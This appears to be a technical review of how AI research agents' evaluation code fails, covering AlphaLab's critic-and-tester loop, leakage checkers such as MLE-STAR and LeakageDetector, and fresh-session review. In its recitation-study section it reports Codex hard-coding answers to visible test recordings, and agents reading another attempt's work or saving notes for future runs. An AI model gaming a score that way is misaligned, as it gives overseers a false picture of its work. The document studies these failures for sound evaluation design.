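The mention of leverage suggests that the code may have used positions of different sizes in some experiments. It may also have calculated a separate ratio from the five trades in each currency and averaged the eight results, in which case one currency with five very similar returns could dominate the score. Or it may have annualized the ratios incorrectly. Multiplying by √252, which is correct for daily returns, instead of √8.4 would make every score about 5.5 times too large. TimesNet's true ratio would then be 0.77, less than the 0.94 expected from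 the best of 29 strategies with no skill and 40 independent trades each.

It is impossible to tell from the scores alone which explanation is right. A simple check set up before the first experiment could have exposed the discrepancy. It would run the backtest on forecasts copied from the actual returns, record the resulting Sharpe ratio as the maximum, and flag any experiment that exceeded it for investigation.

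## What AlphaLab's checks missed, and the redesign that followed

AlphaLab's other campaigns also produced scores that were hard to trust. Hogan and colleagues describe errors that the critic and tester missed and that people later found while reviewing results by hand.

A wrong score can come from the evaluation code, from an experiment that calls it, or from the record of results. AlphaLab's critic and tester check only the evaluation code, and they finish before the first experiment starts. The table sorts the published errors by where they arose. "Probably" marks an inference from the published description.

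| Error | Where it arose | Who noticed it |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped arguments in a correctness check | Evaluation code | The critic, before any experiments |
| A repair that broke `runner.py` | Evaluation code, after its approval | A supervisor agent, too late to help |
| Suspiciously low electricity errors | Probably the experiments | AlphaLab's progress reports and human reviewers |
| Wrong bits per byte | Probably the experiments | The strategist, after the last experiment |
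| Trial runs ranked beside full runs | Record of results | The strategist |

Only one of these errors was clearly in the code the critic reviewed, and the critic caught it. The others probably arose after its review, so a more careful critic would not have prevented them.

### The kernel check

A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU. In one campaign, agents wrote kernels to replace standard operations in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and the score was how much faster each kernel ran than the operation it replaced. A kernel that returns wrong results can be very fast, so the evaluation code first compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's.

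For this it used PyTorch's *torch.allclose*, which accepts two sets of numbers if every pair satisfies

|input − other| ≤ atol + rtol × |other|

The absolute tolerance, `atol`, is 0.00000001 by default, and the relative tolerance, `rtol`, is 0.00001. Of the two values compared, only the second, `other`, affects the tolerance, so the trusted reference belongs there. The critic found that the builder had put the kernel's output there instead. Hogan and colleagues write that this made the check "trivially permissive".

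If swapping the arguments was the only mistake, the documented rule doesn't support that. The table uses AlphaLab's absolute tolerance of 0.001 and assumes the default relative tolerance.

| Reference | Kernel output | Difference | Tolerance, correct order | Tolerance, swapped | Result in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000.01 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.0110001 | Pass |
| 1,000 | 1,000.02 | 0.02 | 0.011 | 0.0110002 | Fail |
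| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.00102 | 0.00103 | Fail |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.00102 | 0.001 | Fail |

When the kernel's output is above a positive reference *r*, the swapped check allows an error of up to (atol + rtol × *r*) ÷ (1 − rtol). With the default rtol, that is 0.001% more than the correct check allows. It would take an rtol of 0.5 to double the allowed error, and at 1 or more, any output above the reference would pass.

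The code may therefore have had another fault. It may have passed the kernel's output as both arguments, which would compare the output with itself and accept almost anything, or it may have used a very large relative tolerance. Both explanations are inferences. Whatever the fault was, the critic found a real mistake before the experiments began.

An absolute tolerance of 0.001 can also be too loose by itself. If an operation divides a total of 1 among 10,000 outputs, each output is about 0.0001, and a kernel that returns only zeros passes in either order. Running the check on a few deliberately wrong kernels would expose both this problem and the original fault.

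### A repair that broke the shared code

The critic approves the evaluation code once, but AlphaLab's workers can still edit it afterwards. In the GPT-5.2 campaign that trained small language models, a worker's attempted fix introduced an indentation error into `runner.py`. Python uses indentation to mark program structure, so the file stopped working and every later experiment failed at launch.

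The failures came among experiments 43 to 50, the last in a budget of 50. AlphaLab's supervisor agent, which steps in when more than 40% of recent experiments fail, found and repaired the faulty line, but by then the campaign had no experiments left.

This error at least caused crashes. If the worker had accidentally changed the program to score only the easier half of the validation data, the experiments would have continued with better scores. The supervisor would have had no failures to respond to, and the critic and tester had already finished their work.

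Locking the file after approval would prevent both kinds of damage. *Agentic Autoresearch for Cell-Edge Power Control* (2026), a study of transmission power in mobile networks, lets its agent edit only the training script. It also checks a SHA-256 hash at every iteration, which is a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the file is edited. If the evaluation code must be repaired, the changed file should go back to the critic and tester.

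### Electricity forecasts that were too good

In a GPT-5.2 campaign on electricity data, several experiments had suspiciously low errors. The RMSE was 89.19 for LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, and 21.82 for an ensemble, which combines the forecasts of several models. Hogan and colleagues think the likely cause was data leakage in feature engineering, the step that turns raw data into model inputs. AlphaLab's automatic progress reports flagged the results, but they stayed in the ranking.

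The ensemble's RMSE of 21.82 is remarkably low even compared with the other suspicious score. Averaging *k* equally accurate forecasts with independent errors divides the RMSE by √*k*. If the ensemble's members were about as accurate as the LightGBM model, whose RMSE was 89.19, it would have needed about 17 of them, because (89.19 ÷ 21.82)² ≈ 16.7. Models trained on the same data usually make similar mistakes, so even 17 would probably not have been enough. Leakage into some members, or into the step that combined them, is a more plausible explanation than averaging.

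Hogan and colleagues classify this as a bug in the evaluation framework. But a leak in the shared code would have been available to every experiment, and they mention only several low scores. Workers also wrote their own inputs, so the leak was more likely in the experiments than in the framework. The critic's embargo note in the exchange-rate campaign was about the same risk.

### Bits per byte

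The score in the language-model campaigns was bits per byte, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, and its loss is the average penalty per token. Losses per token are not comparable between models that divide text differently, because predicting a long token is harder than predicting a single character. Dividing by the average length of a token in bytes solves this:

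bits per byte = loss in nats × log₂(*e*) ÷ bytes per token

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, and it equals log₂(*e*) ≈ 1.443 bits. Lower scores are better.

The best Opus 4.6 model used tokens of about 5.38 bytes, while the best GPT-5.2 model read one byte at a time. The table gives each model's loss, calculated from its published score, and what it would have scored with the other's bytes-per-token value.

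| Model | Loss in nats | Correct bytes per token | Correct score | Score with the other value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2.826 | 5.38 | 0.758 | 4.08 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.672 | 1 | 0.970 | 0.18 |

The wrong value would have made the weaker model look more than four times as good as the real winner. Much smaller mistakes can also change the ranking. The two best Opus models scored 0.7578 and 0.7587, where lower is better. If the code had used 5.37 bytes per token for the first model only, that model would have scored 0.7592 and come second.

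GPT-5.1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, never got this conversion right. Its 33 experiments cost about $40 and produced scores ranging from zero to infinity. A bytes-per-token value of zero would produce infinity, but the published account does not identify the individual mistakes. The strategist diagnosed the problem in the playbook, AlphaLab's shared file of lessons, but only after the budget had been spent.

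Hogan and colleagues say they ran the builder, critic and tester once per domain and copied the resulting evaluation code to every campaign. If that included GPT-5.1-mini's campaign, the faulty conversion was probably in the experiments' own training scripts. The evaluation code could have prevented the problem by counting the bytes in the validation text and doing the conversion itself.

Another easy test is to score a model that gives every token equal probability. Its loss is log₂(*V*) bits per token, where *V* is the number of different tokens. The score should be exactly 8 with 256 possible bytes, and 15 ÷ 5.38 ≈ 2.79 with the Opus model's 32,768 tokens.

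### Trial runs on the leaderboard

Before a worker submits an experiment to the GPU cluster, it does a quick trial run to check that the program works. Some of these trial results ended up on the leaderboard beside results from full runs.

In the language-model campaign, trial scores were about 8.0, the score for random guessing, while full runs scored between about 0.98 and 1.21. A model whose entry still held its trial score would rank below every model with a full-run score, even if it was the best. The strategist wrote in the playbook that mixing the two kinds of score could "invert rankings".

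On the traffic task, a trial run scored 10 forecasts instead of 6,034. This could make a model look better or worse than it was, because traffic on ten quiet roads is easier to predict than traffic on ten busy ones. The builder's code did check for 6,034 forecasts, so either the trial runs bypassed the check or the leaderboard included results that had never passed it.

The critic might have prevented this, since trial and full results are easy to confuse when a program saves them in the same format. The fix would be to store the number of forecasts and the training time with every score, and to rank only complete runs.

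The published traffic results contain another unexplained number. The main comparison gives GPT-5.2's best RMSE as 0.02204, behind Opus at 0.02142. Elsewhere, Hogan and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 reached 0.01837 "in the full evaluation", after a correction for each hour of the forecast. That would beat Opus by 14%, but it is not in the rankings. The correction may have used test data, or the number may come from a different evaluation, but both explanations are guesses.

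### No known catch rate

The published errors do not show how well AlphaLab's critic and tester work. Researchers usually measure a component's contribution with an ablation, removing the component and comparing the results. Hogan and colleagues ran ablations of exploration and the playbook on the language-model task, but never of the critic or the tester.

Without exploration, the best score worsened from 0.970 to 1.091. Without the playbook, it was 0.994, the same as the full system's average over five runs, so that result is not evidence that the playbook helped.

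Removing the critic and comparing scores in the same way would be misleading, because if the critic normally prevents leakage, scores could be better without it. A useful test would be to plant known errors in evaluation code and count how many the loop finds, or to have people audit code written with and without a critic. The MLE-STAR paper, which describes a Google system for machine-learning competitions, did measure the effect of the system's leakage checker.

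The number of observations is also small. Reusing the evaluation code made the comparison between models fairer, but several campaigns in one domain therefore give only one example of the loop. AlphaLab's paper covers five domains, so it describes at most about five loops.

A catch rate is the share of existing errors that are caught. The critic caught at least four errors that the builder then repaired: two in the traffic code, the volatility error in the exchange-rate code and the kernel check. The catch rate was 100% if those loops missed no errors, but 40% if they missed six. The published cases fit either figure because reviewers can count only the missed errors they eventually notice.

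If building and checking the evaluation code costs $1 to $2, as estimated for the traffic campaign, running 100 loops to collect more data would cost about as much in model fees as one campaign. Having people establish which errors the code really contained would cost more.

### AlphaLab 2.0

Hogan and colleagues have since changed how AlphaLab evaluates its models. In the 2026 talk, Rappazzo said the first version had produced some good results but failed on hard problems, which made the team ask "how real" its successes were. He said the team had been too eager to treat the system like a human researcher before they had a clear way to measure its work.

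AlphaLab 2.0 uses a fixed task format similar to a Kaggle competition. The agents receive data and a task description, submit models in containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run), and get back a public score. The user also sees a private score, computed on held-out data.

The new format addresses most of the errors in the first table. If the agents can submit only a model, they cannot break the scoring program or make a mistake converting to bits per byte. The system that computes the score can also keep trial runs off the leaderboard.

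Leakage is harder to exclude. Private data don't protect against it if they contain the same leak, as with Gencay's share-trading strategy, so someone still has to check what information the scoring system gives each model.

The redesign is also less ambitious. The first version could write an evaluation from a dataset and a sentence, but the team has now carefully built 10 to 20 task environments. Rappazzo called building good ones "really, really hard work". He did not report how many errors the new format had prevented.

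The closest equivalent with measured results is AIRA2, the Kaggle system that did much better with fixed, external scoring than with self-reported scores. Hambardzumyan and colleagues gave its agents 80% of the labelled data for training, used another 10% to compute the score that guided the search, and used the last 10% to select the final model. The scoring ran in a separate container.

### The recitation-data study

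*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* shows what can happen when agents optimise a score without held-out data. The study uses a real application that helps people memorise the Quran. Given an automatic transcript of a recording, a program must identify the verses, divide the transcript between them and reject recordings that are not recitation. The score is the sum of the error rates for the three tasks, so lower is better. A program that rejects everything scores 2.0.

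In the first of two experiments, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each made three attempts, with up to 30 changes or one hour per attempt. They could edit only their own solution, and they kept a change if it improved the score on the same 258 recordings. Claude Code's programs averaged 0.078 and Codex's 0.007.

All six programs used the same general method. After 13 changes, when Claude Code had stopped or was about to stop, Codex was only modestly ahead, scoring 0.026 to 0.044 against Claude Code's 0.062 to 0.088 (lower is better). Codex gained most of its final lead later, largely by hard-coding answers to particular recordings. Each Codex program contained 19 to 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude Code's programs contained none. One Codex program paired a garbled transcript with the verse it was supposed to represent.

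The evaluation code had made this easy by printing the correct verses whenever a program got a recording wrong. The instructions did not forbid using them.

Scoring the correct answers, as suggested for the exchange-rate backtest, would have revealed a problem. Two recordings had inconsistent labels, so even the correct answers scored about 0.008. Two of the Codex programs had lower, and therefore better, scores of 0.0050 and 0.0061.

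For the second experiment, the researchers gave the agents 151 recordings and held back 107. They told the agents about the held-out recordings, stopped printing the correct answers and isolated each attempt from the others. After these changes, the hard-coded verse numbers no longer appeared.

| Average score | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, visible recordings | 0.078 | 0.007 |
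| Second experiment, visible recordings | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Second experiment, held-out recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| Same, without the rejection error | 0.121 | 0.085 |

Scores on the visible recordings were still a poor guide to accuracy. The two Codex programs with the best of these scores got about 0.008 on the visible recordings and 0.08 to 0.09 on the held-out ones, roughly ten times worse.

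The held-out average of 0.251 is misleading in the other direction. Only two held-out recordings were not recitation, so mistakenly accepting one added 0.5 to a program's score, and one Codex program did this. Without the rejection error, Codex's programs were better than Claude Code's and more consistent. The held-out data therefore corrected both the visible score and the researchers' expectation that Codex's solutions would transfer badly.

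The study cannot show which change stopped the memorisation, because it made four changes at once and had only three attempts per agent. Withholding the answers may have been enough, since it left the agents much less to copy.

The agents also found information that the researchers had not meant to share. One Codex attempt used a shared version-control database to read another agent's unfinished solution, and Claude Code twice saved notes for "future runs" in its long-term memory. The researchers discarded the contaminated attempts in the second experiment and started them again. They draw five rules from the study:

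1. Keep some data out of the agents' reach, score the final programs on it yourself, and report the difference from the visible score.
2. Let error reports show the inputs and the program's predictions, but never the correct answers.
3. Start every attempt in a fresh copy of the project, with no test data or earlier work on the disk.
4. Check the agent's own memory and settings for information carried over from other attempts.
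5. Report the parts of a combined score separately, and write down hypotheses before the experiment.

AlphaLab 2.0 follows the first rule. Its predecessor deliberately broke the third, because the playbook passes lessons from one experiment to the next.

### When to look at the private score

Held-out data lose their value if people or agents use them repeatedly to make choices. *Agentic Autoresearch for Cell-Edge Power Control* therefore uses the score its agent sees to select a model, then scores that model once on separate simulated data and reports the results of that final test. In the recitation study, by contrast, the developers used the held-out scores to choose a program for their application. The chosen program's score of 0.079, against 0.760 for the old hand-built program, is probably a little optimistic, but selection among a few programs could not explain such a large difference.

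How much a search overfits depends partly on how much data it has. *cua-speedrun* (2026) asked a coding agent to find a way of predicting an AI model's score on 107 tasks from its results on only 32. The agent had results from six models and tried 34 methods. The evaluation code fitted each method to five models and tested it on the sixth, repeating this until each model had been the one tested. The error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, but on a seventh model, which the agent never saw, it rose from 3.90 to 4.00, so the search had overfitted to the first six.

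Choosing a winner is also difficult when candidates calculate their own validation scores. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, compared ways of organising coding agents in Kaggle competitions. When agents made independent attempts, the attempt with the best validation score finished 6.8 percentile points below the attempt with the best hidden-test score. In a single long session, the gap was 1.9 points. They suggest that a single session reuses the same validation code, which makes its scores easier to compare. Part of each gap is unavoidable because the best hidden-test score is partly luck.

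This supports AlphaLab's use of shared evaluation code, but also shows a risk in the team's next plan. Rappazzo says a language model now analyzes the results from the 10 to 20 environments and rewrites AlphaLab to improve them. If the private scores guide those changes, they can no longer serve as a held-out test of the new version. The team would need to keep some environments out of the rewriting, and with so few in total, each one it sets aside noticeably reduces the results available to guide the changes.

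## MLE-STAR: one leakage check without a loop

AlphaLab's critic reviews one shared program before the experiments start, so it doesn't check the code that workers write later. MLE-STAR, an agent from Google Cloud and the Korean university KAIST, has a simpler check that covers every new script. Before a script runs, a language model looks for data leakage and rewrites the code if it finds any, but there is no review of the rewritten code.

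*MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent built for Kaggle competitions. The agent searches the web for suitable models, writes a first script and then improves one part of it at a time. Each script splits the labelled data, trains a model and prints a validation score, so it contains its own evaluation code. On 22 past competitions, the agent reached medal level in 44% of attempts with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small and now old Google model, and in 64% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

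The check has to be quick because the agent writes so many scripts. With the standard settings, it makes two parallel runs of 16 refinements each, or 32 scripts, not counting first drafts and combined solutions. Running a 40-minute loop like the one on AlphaLab's traffic task on each script would take about 21 hours, and the agent has only 24 hours per competition.

### How the checker works

The published prompts show the following steps:

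1. A language model receives the whole script. It copies out the block that prepares the validation and test data, and answers yes or no to whether there is leakage.
2. If the answer is no, the script runs unchanged.
3. If the answer is yes, a second call to the model receives the block and rewrites it.
4. MLE-STAR puts the new block in place of the old one and runs the script.

In their main description, Nam and colleagues have the model check only the extracted block for leakage, because reading a long script in full is inefficient. Their prompts instead give it the whole script, so it could notice a later line that trains on the validation rows before the script computes the score. But the second call can change only the block it receives, so a leak elsewhere in the script would remain.

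The second call also has to find the fault again, because the first returns no explanation. AlphaLab's critic gives the builder a list of findings with line numbers, which makes it easier to repair the code correctly.

Step 4 works only if the model copied the original block exactly. Python's text-replacement function leaves the text unchanged, without an error, when it cannot find the passage to replace. If MLE-STAR uses that function, as its notation suggests, a small copying mistake would discard the repair.

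### A median that includes the test rows

Nam and colleagues give an example of leaking code that fills in missing values in a table of passengers:

1. `pd.concat([train_df, test_df])` stacks the training and test rows in one table.
2. The next line lists three numeric columns: age, spending on room service and spending at the food court.
3. A loop goes through these columns and uses `isnull().any()` to check each one for missing values.
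4. `median()` finds the middle value of the column across all rows, including the test rows.
5. `fillna(median_val)` writes that value into every gap.

The leak occurs in the fourth step and reaches the training data in the fifth. Suppose the known ages are 20, 30 and 40 in the training rows, and 50 and 60 in the test rows. A training row with no recorded age gets the overall median of 40 instead of the training median of 30.

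The corrected script calls `preprocess_data` twice. The first call receives the training rows, computes the statistics and returns them. The second receives the test rows and fills in their missing values with the training statistics.

This leak probably had little effect on the score. With thousands of similar rows, the two medians would be close, and Sharma found almost no effect from a comparable mistake in rescaling columns. A result in Nam and colleagues' appendix also supports this. A script for Spaceship Titanic, a competition to predict which passengers were "transported", had exactly the same validation accuracy with and without the step that filled in missing values.

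### The run without the checker

A more serious leak appeared when MLE-STAR worked on Spaceship Titanic with the checker switched off. As the agent refined its script, the validation score rose and the test score fell.

| | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before refinement | 81.9% | 80.3% | 1.6 |
| After refinement | 86.8% | 73.4% | 13.3 |

Nam and colleagues found that the script had built model inputs from the column `Transported`, which contains the answers. The validation rows come from the labelled data and have this column, but the test rows do not.

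For example, a script might add a column with the share of people in each cabin who were transported. For a passenger alone in a cabin, that share is the answer. A model that learns to rely on this column will do very well on the validation rows. On the test rows, the script has to fill the column with a default value, so the model can no longer use the feature it relied on most. This explains why the test score fell instead of just failing to improve.

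A gap between validation and test scores can have other causes, including chance. A log from the same competition implies about 1,390 validation rows, so an accuracy of 82% has a standard error of √(0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 1,390), or about one point. If the test set is about as large, the gap has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Chance could therefore plausibly explain the first gap, but the second is about nine standard errors.

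MLE-STAR also keeps the script with the best validation score, which favours scripts that scored well by chance. By the formula used earlier for Sharpe ratios, choosing the best of 16 equally good scripts would add only about two points to the validation score, and it would not lower the test score. A difference between the test rows and the labelled rows could also cause a gap between the two scores, but the first script did almost equally well on both sets of rows.

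A bug in the final step is harder to rule out from the scores alone. After the search, another agent rewrites the winning script to load the test data and save its predictions. If that agent prepared the test rows differently by mistake, test accuracy would fall without any leakage. The gap was a good reason to inspect the script, but the evidence of leakage is that the script used the answer column.

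The absence of a gap doesn't rule out leakage either. The median in the earlier example used test rows, so any benefit could also appear in the test score and leave no gap.

This run shows that leakage can ruin a search, but it is weak evidence that the checker prevents leakage. The run covers only one competition, and Nam and colleagues do not report the same run with the checker switched on. The full system averaged 80.9% on the test data over five runs, which is reassuring but not a matched comparison. They did make a matched comparison for the component that checks whether scripts use all the supplied data files. Google announced that it has released the code (Yoon and Nam, 2025, *MLE-STAR*), so other researchers could run the missing experiment.

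### Compared with a builder, critic and tester

MLE-STAR's check needs no iteration cap because it makes at most two model calls. It also covers the experiments' own code, so a similar check might have caught the leak that probably caused AlphaLab's suspicious electricity forecasts.

MLE-STAR always rewrites the code when its check reports leakage, even if the report is wrong. The second prompt presents the leak as a fact, so a model that receives correct code may well change something that worked. In AlphaLab, the builder can at least examine the critic's finding before changing anything.

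MLE-STAR's debugging agent handles a bad rewrite if it crashes, but a bad rewrite that runs gets a score, and MLE-STAR builds on it if the score is high enough. By contrast, AlphaLab's critic rereads the repaired code, and its tester then runs it on cases with known answers.

The MLE-STAR prompts are also narrower than the AlphaLab critic's task. They cover leakage between training, validation and test data, but not metric errors such as the wrong seasonal period in AlphaLab's traffic code.

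### LeakageDetector and fixed rules

Some leakage is regular enough for a program to find without a language model. LeakageDetector, the tool from AlOmar and colleagues, recognises three patterns:

- Overlap leakage: the training data contain test rows or altered copies of them.
- Preprocessing leakage: the program calculates something from training and test rows together and uses the result to prepare the training data.
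- Multi-test leakage: the program evaluates models repeatedly on the same test data and has no fresh data for a final score.

The detection method comes from *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022). The paper's program traces each table through the code without running it. It labels common library functions by whether they treat each row separately or combine information across rows. For example, filling gaps with a given value treats rows separately, while computing an average combines them. The program reports preprocessing leakage when a combined result includes test rows and then reaches the training data. MLE-STAR's median example fits this pattern.

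Yang and colleagues tested the method on notebooks, which mix code with its output. In 94 notebooks that they had labelled by hand, it gave 41 warnings, 40 of them correct, and missed 19 of the 59 leaks. Six of the misses involved libraries it did not support. Its overall accuracy was 92.9%, but this counts three yes-or-no answers per notebook, and the correct answer was usually no, so a program that never gave a warning would have scored 79%.

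AlOmar and colleagues rely on these figures and did not measure LeakageDetector's accuracy separately. The same is true of Truong, Zhang and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *LeakageDetector 2.0*, adapts the tool to notebooks and lets users ask a language model for a repair. The built-in repairs often need a person to finish them. For multi-test leakage, for instance, the new version inserts a call to a function that loads fresh test data, but someone still has to find the data.

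Yang and colleagues also ran their analysis on public code. It flagged preprocessing leakage in 12% of notebooks from GitHub, but in 56% of the most popular notebooks from two Kaggle competitions. The Kaggle habit that *SemPipes* reports in agents' programs causes this kind of leakage, because the programs join the training and test tables before rescaling columns or filling in missing values.

Fixed rules always give the same answer for the same code, so if a warning disappears after a repair, it disappeared because the code changed. They also take only about three seconds per notebook. But they do not measure how much a leak matters. Yang and colleagues built an example with 10,000 columns of random numbers and random answers, where no model can really do better than 50%. Choosing the 25 most promising columns before splitting the data raised the reported accuracy to 76%. Both this and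 a slightly wrong median are preprocessing leakage, and the rules treat them the same way.

The main limitation is that the rules don't take into account what a column means, so they can't flag a monthly salary used to predict a yearly salary. Yang and colleagues deliberately left out such cases, along with wrong splits of time series, because detecting either requires an understanding of the data. Whether the rules would catch the `Transported` leak depends on how the script used the answers. If it averaged them over all labelled rows before splitting the rows, the rules could flag preprocessing leakage. If it copied each row's answer into another column, the leak would match none of the three patterns.

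### Language models on the same job

Language models can in principle use the meaning of a column to detect leakage, but early results were poor. *Navigating Pitfalls* (Kumar, Lones and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on code containing 20 common machine-learning mistakes. The models found fewer than half and had particular trouble with leakage.

Two studies from 2026 show more clearly what the instructions contribute. In *scicode-lint*, Samsonau (2026) used large models to write a detailed question about each kind of mistake, then had a small model, Qwen3-8B, apply the questions to code. One test used Yang and colleagues' labelled notebooks. In *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) wrote 48 pairs of trading backtests, each with a flawed and a correct version, and varied what they told the model. The flaws included leakage, lookahead bias and unrealistic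 trading costs.

The table also includes Luo and colleagues' results for leakage alone, from a model that had the paper, code and logs of each project.

| Checker | Material | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules (Yang and colleagues) | 94 notebooks | 68% | 2% of warnings |
| Qwen3-8B (Samsonau) | Labelled notebooks, preprocessing leakage only | 100% | 35% of warnings |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Luo and colleagues) | 200 research projects, half with leakage | 83% | 22% of clean projects |
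| DeepSeek V4 Flash, no list of flaws (Ulesov and colleagues) | 48 pairs of backtests | 73% | 94% of correct backtests |
| Same model, with a list | Same | 100% | 21% of correct backtests |
| Same model, with a list and a note that correct code is common | Same | 100% | 0% of correct backtests |

Giving DeepSeek a list of flaws made an especially large difference for the kind of leak in MLE-STAR's median example. DeepSeek found only one of six cases in which code prepared the data using the full sample when it had no list, but found all six when it had one. This supports asking specifically about leakage, as MLE-STAR does, although six artificial examples are very few.

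Good instructions work better for some models and leaks than for others. Even when told that correct code is common, GPT-4o mini objected to 38 of the 48 correct backtests. Qwen3-8B caught only 18% of multi-test leakage and no overlap leakage, which the fixed rules can detect. It makes sense to use both a model and the fixed rules, since the rules need almost no compute and their warnings are usually right.

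False alarms matter more when most scripts are correct. Suppose 10 of every 100 scripts leak, and MLE-STAR's checker has the error rates that Luo and colleagues measured. The checker would rewrite about eight leaking scripts and 20 correct ones. Its real error rates could be better or worse, because Luo and colleagues planted rather obvious leaks by adding the test set to the training data.

Finding the right lines does not guarantee a good repair either. When Ulesov and colleagues gave DeepSeek both the list and the note that correct code is common, it identified the faulty lines in all 48 flawed backtests but proposed the wrong kind of fix for six. Their keyword-based scoring may have rejected some valid suggestions, but the result is still a reason to check repairs before using them.

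MLE-STAR could check each rewritten script once more and discard it if it still leaks, which would not require an open-ended loop. Losing one script matters little when the search produces dozens. AlphaLab cannot discard its evaluation code so easily, because every experiment in the campaign depends on it.

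## Cross-Context Review and Anthropic's evaluator: separating the critic from the builder

AlphaLab's critic reviews the evaluation code without seeing the conversation in which the builder wrote it. Hogan and colleagues did not test whether this helps. Other researchers have compared reviews in new and existing sessions, and their results support using a new session less strongly than the popularity of the practice suggests.

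### What a fresh context removes, and what it costs

Suppose a builder writing a backtest assumes that each price's timestamp is the time traders could first see it, and so concludes that its inputs need no lag. If the timestamps actually mark the start of the trading day, the backtest has lookahead bias. A critic that has read the builder's reasoning may accept the assumption and check only that the code is consistent with it. A critic that has only the code is more likely to ask why there is no lag.

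That critic can also go wrong, because it may lack facts that the builder had. If the builder's code dates prices correctly because the user explained the supplier's system, a critic that hasn't seen the conversation may report a leak that doesn't exist. It can miss errors for the same reason. If the user mentioned that the supplier revises its figures a month later, code that uses the revised figures too early will look normal to a critic that doesn't know about the revisions.

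A sensible compromise is to give the critic the facts but not the builder's reasoning. AlphaLab does roughly this by giving every agent the adapter's description of the data and the metric.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, gives two further reasons for starting the review in a fresh context. First, the reviewer has less to distract it, because a long working conversation can exceed 50,000 tokens, while the finished work and a request to review it take about 5,000. Second, models tend to favour their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that they judge actions as more correct when they believe they took those actions themselves, especially if they have just done so. Anthropic sells a grading service built on the same idea. Its documentation, *Define outcomes*, explains that the grader has a separate context so that the main agent's choices don't influence it.

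A developer who separates the critic from the builder can change three things:

- **The session.** The critic no longer sees the builder's conversation, but it is the same model with the same knowledge and habits.
- **The prompt.** The critic gets a different job, such as looking for lookahead bias. This can matter a great deal, as it did when DeepSeek received a list of flaws to look for in trading backtests.
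- **The model.** The critic has different training, so it may know different things and make different mistakes.

In AlphaLab's GPT-5.2 traffic campaign, the critic ran on the same model as the builder but had its own session and prompt. The campaign therefore doesn't show whether the critic's successes came from the separate session or the separate prompt.

### The Cross-Context Review experiment

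Song tested the effect of the session on 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten short Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them all, and five errors were then deliberately added to each, 150 in total. One error made a program that counts business days treat only Sunday as the weekend, so it counted Saturdays too.

The same model then reviewed each piece three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews. A program matched the findings to the planted errors by location, keywords and type.

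Precision is the share of findings that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the review finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 equals twice the number of correct findings divided by the sum of the number of findings and the number of planted errors. If a review reports three problems and two of them are among the five planted errors, its precision is 67%, its recall is 40% and its F1 is 4 ÷ 8 = 50%. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A review that reports only one problem, correctly, has 100% precision and 20% recall, which average 60%, but its F1 is only 33%.

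The table gives the corrected averages from the second version of the paper. The last column compares each condition with the fresh session. It gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the two were equally good, adjusted for three comparisons.

| Condition | What the reviewer had | Precision | Recall | F1 | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | – |
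| Single same-session review | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 0.26 |
| New session, told the context | The work and the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 0.057 |
| Second same-session review | The conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 0.004 |

Song calculated F1 for each review and then averaged the results, so the F1 figures differ slightly from those calculated from average precision and recall.

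Only the last difference is statistically supported. The experiment does not show that reviewing in a fresh session works better than asking the model to review its work once in the original session. The same-session review found slightly more of the planted errors, though with lower precision.

### How the revision weakened the first version

The first version of the paper said that the fresh session beat all three alternatives, but it had tested this only on the first of three runs. The fresh session's F1 was 37.2% in that run, then 25.0% and 23.7% in the next two. That version also said that the ranking was the same in every run, but the fresh session came first only in run 1.

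While reusing the data, Song also found a problem in one run of the single same-session reviews. The script that saved the results already contained 92% of that run's findings word for word, so nobody could confirm that the model had produced them. Song excluded the run, which had the condition's lowest F1 (19.4%), and this raised the condition's average from 24.5% to 27.1%. With the run included, all three comparisons would have been significant. The other same-model runs are also unverified because their records don't contain the model's raw output.

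Even the surviving result depends heavily on the first run. Across runs 2 and 3, the fresh session averaged 24.4% and the second same-session review averaged 23.2%, a difference of only 1.2 percentage points.

The wording of the prompts may also have affected the result. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a follow-up study, includes the planned prompts. The one for the second same-session review asked the model to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before. If the model therefore left out errors it had already reported, its recall would fall even if the second review was useful. The same-session reviews were also in Korean, while many of the fresh-session reviews were in English. The matching program compared their wording with Korean descriptions, so it may have scored the English reviews too low.

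The result is still a reason not to repeat a review in the same session, which takes extra computation and showed no benefit here. A loop with several rounds can instead give the critic a new session each time, but it then needs another way to track which objections the builder has already answered.

### How low the scores are

The average fresh-session review reported 4.5 problems, but only 1.4 of them matched one of the five planted errors. Fresh-session review did better on the most serious errors, finding 40% of them. Its F1 on Python programs was 40.7%.

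Some unmatched findings may have been real faults that existed before Song's experiment added any, so the true precision could be higher than 31.5%. The matching program could also count a finding as correct if it pointed to the right line without identifying the error, and nobody checked the matches by hand.

These figures are a reason not to treat a clean review as proof that the code is correct, but they don't estimate AlphaLab's catch rate. Song's prompt asked five general questions, about facts, consistency, suitability for the intended environment, possible misreadings and missing content. AlphaLab's critic has a narrower task and can search the web.

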